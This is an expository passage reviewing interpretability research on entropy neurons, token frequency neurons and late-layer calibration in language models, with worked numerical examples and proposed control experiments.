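A direct effect of this kind would be a poor way to limit copying in general. A neuron's output vector is fixed, so a higher activation always moves the odds between "Toyota" and "Microsoft" in the same direction. A neuron that raises the odds of "Microsoft" would limit copying when the false statement mentions Toyota but encourage it when the false statement mentions Microsoft, unless its activation also depended on which answer was in the context.

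The way the prompts were made could still consistently bias the results. The false answers are always ones to which the model gave low probability, so they may tend to be rarer words than the remembered answers. A neuron that slightly raises the probability of common words would then appear to suppress copying. A test with prompts whose false answers are as common as the remembered ones would show whether this happens.

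The last layer also probably does not decide between copying and remembering in most cases. In their earlier study, Tighidet and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict whether a model would copy or remember, based on its internal activations. Using activations from the 15th layer of Pythia-1.4B, the classifier was right up to 87 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the choice is often largely settled well before the entropy neurons become active.

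The neurons' effect on confidence would appear in the probability of the copied answer, which greedy decoding does not show. Flattening the prediction makes the copied answer less probable when it leads, as it usually does in these prompts, but can make it more probable when the remembered answer leads. For example, if the remembered answer has a logit of 4, the copied answer 2 and a third candidate 0, halving the logits raises the probability of the copied answer from 12 to 24 per cent. An entropy neuron that works through the LayerNorm scale therefore reduces confidence in whichever answer is ahead, copied or remembered.

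## Token frequency neurons and other sources of confidence

Lowering a model's confidence helps only if the model was overconfident. An entropy neuron can therefore make predictions less trustworthy by raising their entropy.

### Entropy, confidence and calibration

Entropy measures how spread out a whole prediction is. In calibration research, confidence usually means the probability of the top-ranked token alone, so one prediction can have both higher confidence and higher entropy than another. A prediction split evenly between two tokens has a confidence of 0.5 and an entropy of 0.69 nats. A prediction that gives 0.6 to one token and 0.1 to each of four others has a confidence of 0.6 and an entropy of 1.23 nats.

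Calibration compares confidence with results. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) gives the standard definition: of all the predictions to which a model assigns confidence $c$, a share $c$ should be correct. To measure how far a model is from this, researchers sort $N$ predictions into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

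Here $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, $\text{acc}$ is the share of them that are correct, and $\text{conf}$ is their average confidence. Calibration error is computed over a collection of predictions checked against the right answers, unlike entropy and confidence, which can be computed for a single prediction.

Suppose a model makes many predictions with logits of 2, 1 and 0, and a neuron halves the logits every time. The first token still has the highest logit, so accuracy doesn't change.

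| | Confidence | Entropy | Calibration error if the first token is right 66.5% of the time | Calibration error if it is right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.665 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| After | 0.506 | 1.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

The entropy rises by the same amount in both cases. Calibration gets much worse in the first and much better in the second.

Stolfo and colleagues believe that entropy neurons help calibrate the model's confidence, but they measured entropy and loss, not calibration error. Loss is a reasonable substitute because miscalibration raises it, but ranking the tokens badly also raises it.

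### Falling back on token frequencies

A model that ignored the context and always predicted each token with its overall frequency would be perfectly calibrated but nearly useless. It would still have a lower loss than a model that gave every token the same probability. For example, if three tokens make up 66.5, 24.5 and 9 per cent of a text, predicting those frequencies everywhere gives an average loss of 0.83, while predicting equal probabilities gives 1.10. A model should therefore fall back on token frequencies when the context provides little information about the next token. An entropy neuron generally can't produce this fallback, because shrinking the logits moves the prediction towards equal probabilities.

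Stolfo and colleagues looked for neurons that adjust confidence by shifting the model's predictions toward or away from the overall token frequencies. They started with Pythia 410M because its training text, the Pile, was publicly released, so they could count how often each token occurs. Across 10,000 tokens, predictions with higher entropy tended to be closer to these frequencies, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the prediction from the token frequencies.

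They then defined a frequency direction. If $f_v$ is the frequency of token $v$, its entry in the direction is

$$v_{\text{freq},v}=\ln f_v-\text{mean}(\ln f)$$

The log-frequency vector has one entry, $\log f_v$, for each vocabulary token $v$, where $f_v$ is the token's frequency. It is therefore a direction in logit space, not in the residual stream. Adding $t$ times this vector to the logits multiplies each token's probability by $f_v^{\,t}$, before renormalization. A positive $t$ makes common tokens more likely relative to rare ones, and a negative $t$ does the reverse.

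To find neurons that act along this direction, they mean-ablated each last-layer neuron, which changes the logits from $\mathbf{l}$ to $\mathbf{l}^{-i}$, and then put the component along the frequency direction back to its original value:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{l}}^{-i}=\mathbf{l}^{-i}+\frac{\mathbf{l}\cdot\mathbf{v}_{\text{freq}}-\mathbf{l}^{-i}\cdot\mathbf{v}_{\text{freq}}}{\|\mathbf{v}_{\text{freq}}\|^2}\,\mathbf{v}_{\text{freq}}$$

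For the three tokens above, the frequency direction is (1, 0, −1). If ablating a neuron changes the logits from (2, 0, −2) to (3, 0.2, −3.2), the correction subtracts 1.1 times the direction and leaves (1.9, 0.2, −2.1). This is close to the original logits because nearly all of the neuron's effect was along the frequency direction.

The change in loss with the correction is the neuron's direct effect, and the change without it is the total effect. As in the test that freezes the LayerNorm scale, $1-\text{DE}/\text{TE}$ estimates the share of the total effect that passes through the blocked route. The estimate also has the same weakness. In Pythia 1B and GPT-2 Small, it is strongly negative for some neurons, which suggests that their effect along the frequency direction counteracts their other effects.

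Stolfo and colleagues found a group of last-layer neurons in Pythia 410M that have a substantial part of their effect through the frequency direction, and named them token frequency neurons. Ablating these neurons changed the prediction's divergence from the token frequencies about as much as ablating some of the entropy neurons did. They found similar neurons in Pythia 1B and GPT-2 Small, where the frequency direction accounted for about 0.6 of the neurons' effect. GPT-2's training text isn't public, so they estimated its token frequencies from 500 million tokens of OpenWebText, a dataset made to imitate that text.

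The importance of these neurons differs between models. In Pythia 1B they changed the divergence about as much as the entropy neurons did, but in GPT-2 Small the entropy neurons had a considerably larger effect. Entropy neurons affect the divergence because rescaling the logits also rescales their component along the frequency direction.

### A shift compared with a rescaling

In the three-token vocabulary, the first token is common and the third is rare. A token frequency neuron subtracts the frequency direction (1, 0, −1) from the logits, while an entropy neuron halves them.

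| Context | Change | Logits | Probabilities | Entropy | Divergence from token frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common token leads | None | 2, 0, −2 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| | Shift | 1, 0, −1 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.83 | 0 |
| | Halving | 1, 0, −1 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Rare token leads | None | −1, 0, 1 | 0.090, 0.245, 0.665 | 0.83 | 1.15 |
| | Shift | −2, 0, 2 | 0.016, 0.117, 0.867 | 0.44 | 2.46 |
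| | Halving | −0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.186, 0.307, 0.506 | 1.02 | 0.64 |

When the common token leads, the two neurons happen to have the same effect. When the rare token leads, halving the logits still flattens the prediction, but the shift sharpens it. The shift can also change the tokens' order, as when logits of 0.4, 0 and −0.4 become −0.6, 0 and 0.6, making the rare token the most likely.

Neuron 23.417, in the last layer of Pythia 410M, behaves like the shift in the table. Its output points against the frequency direction, so it suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. On ordinary web text, Stolfo and colleagues found that the neuron brings predictions closer to the token frequencies, raises their entropy, and slightly raises the loss where the model's first choice is right. The neuron's output direction would suggest that it moves predictions further from the token frequencies instead.

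They infer that the model is, on average, biased towards common tokens even beyond their frequency. The algebra supports part of this. As the logits move along the frequency direction, the divergence changes at the rate

$$\mathbb{E}_p[v_{\text{freq}}]-\mathbb{E}_f[v_{\text{freq}}]$$

where the first average uses the model's prediction as weights and the second uses the token frequencies. A small push against common tokens therefore reduces the divergence only where the prediction already leans towards common tokens more than the frequencies do.

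But this may not be a general bias of the model. The plot for this neuron covers only positions where the top-ranked token was correct, and those probably include many easy, common tokens such as commas and "the". The experiments also used web text from C4, while the frequencies came from the Pile, which contains a lot of code and scientific writing. Even a model that predicted web text perfectly could appear to overuse everyday English words compared with the Pile. Computing the frequencies from C4 and averaging over all positions would remove both problems.

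On repeated text, the effect of neuron 23.417 reverses. Stolfo and colleagues gave Pythia 410M passages that appear twice in a row and tracked six token frequency neurons. Four of them, including 23.417, became much more active in the second copy. Clipping the activations of 23.417 and two others raised entropy more than clipping ten random neurons did, so their extra activity was making the model more confident. Clipping 23.417 tended to raise the loss where it was low and reduce it where it was high, so the neuron's effect was the opposite of the hedging by GPT-2 Small's neuron 11.2378.

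The rare-token rows of the table suggest why. When a model copies a name, the token it predicts is rare and the main alternatives may be common, so suppressing common tokens sharpens the prediction. Nobody has tested this explanation. If it is right, neuron 23.417 can't be a general control for confidence as an entropy neuron can, because its effect depends on which tokens are likely.

### Confidence after post-training

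Post-training is known to change a model's confidence, so studying it could test whether entropy neurons account for that change. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) explains why a change is likely. In its theory, a model is calibrated when certain simple adjustments to its predictions can't lower the cross-entropy loss. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both minimise this loss. Reinforcement learning from human feedback optimises something else, so the theory gives no reason to expect calibration afterwards, though it doesn't rule it out.

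Du and colleagues found almost the same entropy neurons before and after post-training, but didn't check whether the neurons' activity had changed. They also relied on earlier studies for the claim that post-trained models differ in confidence from base models, and didn't measure the difference in the models they compared.

Another result in the same paper makes a change in activity more plausible. Du and colleagues looked for a direction in the residual stream that makes a model refuse requests. Adding the direction they found in Llama-3.1-8B Instruct made that model refuse every harmless request they tried, but adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8 per cent of the time. Post-training had thus changed the internal signals for refusal considerably. If it also changed signals about uncertainty, the same entropy neurons would receive different inputs. How much these neurons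 contribute to the confidence of post-trained models is still unknown.

### Confidence changes over several late layers

If the last MLP block were solely responsible for calibration, a model's calibration error should stay high until the last layer. Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, tracked this error through Phi-2, whose last layer is number 31. They used MMLU, a set of four-option questions in 57 subjects, and applied the logit lens to the residual stream after every layer to find the top-ranked answer and its confidence.

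Accuracy stays near the 25 per cent expected from guessing until about layer 22, then rises and levels off around layer 26. The calibration error keeps rising until about layer 28, then falls through layers 29 to 31 while accuracy changes little. Joshi and colleagues call this a confidence correction phase and report similar trends in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B.

Neurons in the last block can't affect the logit lens predictions at layers 29 and 30, so something else must start the decline, perhaps including entropy neurons in earlier layers. This is the best evidence that late calibration isn't confined to the last MLP block. However, it depends on the logit lens, and the model never outputs the prediction that the lens extracts from layer 28. That prediction may be poorly calibrated only because the residual stream isn't yet in a form that the unembedding can decode accurately.

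Joshi and colleagues also tried to test the role of the null space directly by rebuilding Phi-2's unembedding matrix without its smallest 5, 10 or 15 per cent of singular values. Accuracy barely changed, and the calibration error fluctuated slightly in both directions, so they infer that these singular values contribute only a little to calibration.

Removing directions from $W_U$ doesn't switch entropy neurons off, because it leaves the LayerNorm scale unchanged. An entropy neuron would still shrink the logits and lose only its small direct effect. The standard account of entropy neurons therefore predicts little change. A proper test would remove the same directions from the residual stream before the normalisation, so that the scale can change too.

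Their last experiment concerns a "calibration direction". They took the change that each of the last three layers makes to the residual stream, scaled each change to length 1 and averaged the three:

$$\hat{\mathbf{c}}=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=29}^{31}\frac{\mathbf{A}_i-\mathbf{A}_{i-1}}{\|\mathbf{A}_i-\mathbf{A}_{i-1}\|}$$

where $\mathbf{A}_i$ is the residual stream after layer $i$. Adding a small multiple of this vector lowered Phi-2's calibration error without reducing its accuracy. A direction computed from the humanities questions also worked for other MMLU subjects and for TruthfulQA, a separate set of questions. It didn't carry over to Mistral or Llama-2, and the correction phase itself was harder to isolate in reasoning tasks.

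The direction overlaps with singular directions of all sizes, not just the smallest, which Joshi and colleagues take as a sign that its mechanism differs from that of entropy neurons. But both mechanisms may involve raising the LayerNorm scale. The direction is an average of vectors that the model has just added to the residual stream, so the stream probably already has a component along it. Adding more of the direction would then increase the stream's norm and raise the LayerNorm scale, which would flatten an overconfident prediction. Repeating the experiment with the scale frozen would show how much of the improvement comes from this effect.

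Entropy starts to change many layers before the late changes in calibration. In *Entropy-Lens*, Ali, Caso and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens to 12 models from the GPT, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and recorded the entropy after each layer. In GPT models, entropy starts high and gradually falls. In Llama models, it starts low, rises to a long plateau and drops near the end. Within a family, models of different sizes have similar entropy curves when layer position is expressed as a fraction of total depth. Ali and colleagues didn't compare confidence with accuracy, so their results don't measure calibration, but the results make it unlikely that a few last-layer neurons set most of the final entropy.

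### Signals that predict whether an answer is right

A neuron that adjusts the spread of a prediction needs a signal of when the model is likely to be wrong. Several recent studies have found such signals well before the output. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026), before a model had produced the first token of its answer, a small set of "value neurons" predicted whether the answer would be correct. Averaged over four models and two benchmarks, these neurons predicted correctness better than the next-token probability, the model's stated confidence and a classifier that used the full internal state.

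*Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?* (2025) reports that the number of active neurons correlates with the entropy of the output. This correlation is consistent with a distributed process, but it doesn't show that activating more neurons changes the entropy. It is also unknown whether entropy neurons receive input from value neurons or anything like them.

Models can also state their confidence in words, and researchers can change the confidence they state. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for information about accuracy in the residual stream and separately constructs vectors that shift a model's stated confidence. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) builds such a vector by subtracting the average residual stream of the 25 least confident answers from that of the 25 most confident. In the main experiments, the added vector is 6 or 15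 per cent as long as the residual stream. Adding a vector of that length at a right angle to the stream would raise a normalisation scale by only about 0.2 or 1.1 per cent, so the vector probably works through later layers that respond to its direction.

Stated confidence and token probability seem to be partly separate in language models. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) isolated a direction for each in Gemma 4, after removing what the two have in common. Steering along either direction changed how often the model declined to answer. Steering towards low stated confidence had a clear effect, while steering towards high stated confidence had a smaller one, possibly because the model seldom declined anyway. Entropy neurons rescale token probabilities, but there is no evidence yet on whether they also affect stated confidence.

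Some of this work aims to reduce errors. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) pushes intermediate layers towards states with higher confidence, as measured by a separate score. The method doesn't use entropy neurons, and it is meant to change the answer. Scaling up the final logits would also raise confidence, but under greedy decoding it would almost always leave the answer unchanged.

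### Entropy neurons and the detection of errors

Developers often use high entropy as a warning that an answer may be false. Entropy neurons could make this warning less reliable if they raise the entropy of correct answers. *INTRYGUE* argues that this happens when a model answers from retrieved documents. Induction heads help the model copy the right answer, which lowers the entropy, but they also activate entropy neurons, which raise it again.

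The experiments support each of these steps. Ablating the five strongest induction heads on correctly answered questions from CoQA raised both loss and entropy more than ablating five random heads did. It also typically reduced the activations of the entropy neurons in all three models tested, which extends the finding from GPT-2 Small to more realistic text. Ablating the heads removes both their main effect on confidence and the entropy neurons' correction. Entropy still rises, so the main effect is larger than the correction.

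The proposed remedy multiplies the entropy by a measure of how inactive the induction heads are. This measure is high when the heads' attention concentrates on a single token, which happens when they have nothing to copy. A high entropy is therefore given less weight when the heads are copying.

The researchers evaluated the method by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen false answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. On web search questions with Llama-2-7B, the method's AUROC was 0.72, compared with 0.65 for maximum entropy alone. On news summaries with the same model, both had an AUROC of 0.60.

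These gains don't show that the method works by correcting for entropy neurons, whose activations it never uses. The inactivity of the induction heads predicted false answers fairly well on its own, with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.73 in four settings. Combining it with entropy could help simply because each signal adds information the other lacks. A more direct test would be to ablate the entropy neurons, recompute the entropy of the same answers and check whether the new entropy detects errors better.

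### Dedicated circuitry or a small part of a larger process

Stolfo and colleagues describe entropy neurons as part of "dedicated circuitry" for calibrating confidence. Their best argument is that these neurons are specialised, doing little apart from changing the LayerNorm scale. But a neuron can be dedicated to changing the scale and still account for little of a model's calibration, and they expect that many other components contribute.

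Ablating the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium lowered its average entropy by only about 3 per cent, and models without LayerNorm seem to be overconfident for reasons beyond these neurons. Averages do understate what a neuron can do in particular contexts. Neuron 11.2378, for example, has a much larger effect on repeated text. Most likely, many layers together determine how spread out the prediction is, and a few specialised neurons make a late correction that has a large effect on some tokens but very little on most.

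Even a clear rise in calibration error after ablating a neuron wouldn't prove that the neuron's function is calibration. Training adjusts all of a model's components together, so removing almost any component that affects the size of the logits would leave the others poorly matched. To account for this, one could clip the entropy neurons, choose the single temperature that best restores the model's calibration, and then measure loss and calibration error on new text. If using one temperature for every token repaired the damage, the neurons' token-by-token adjustments would be contributing very little.
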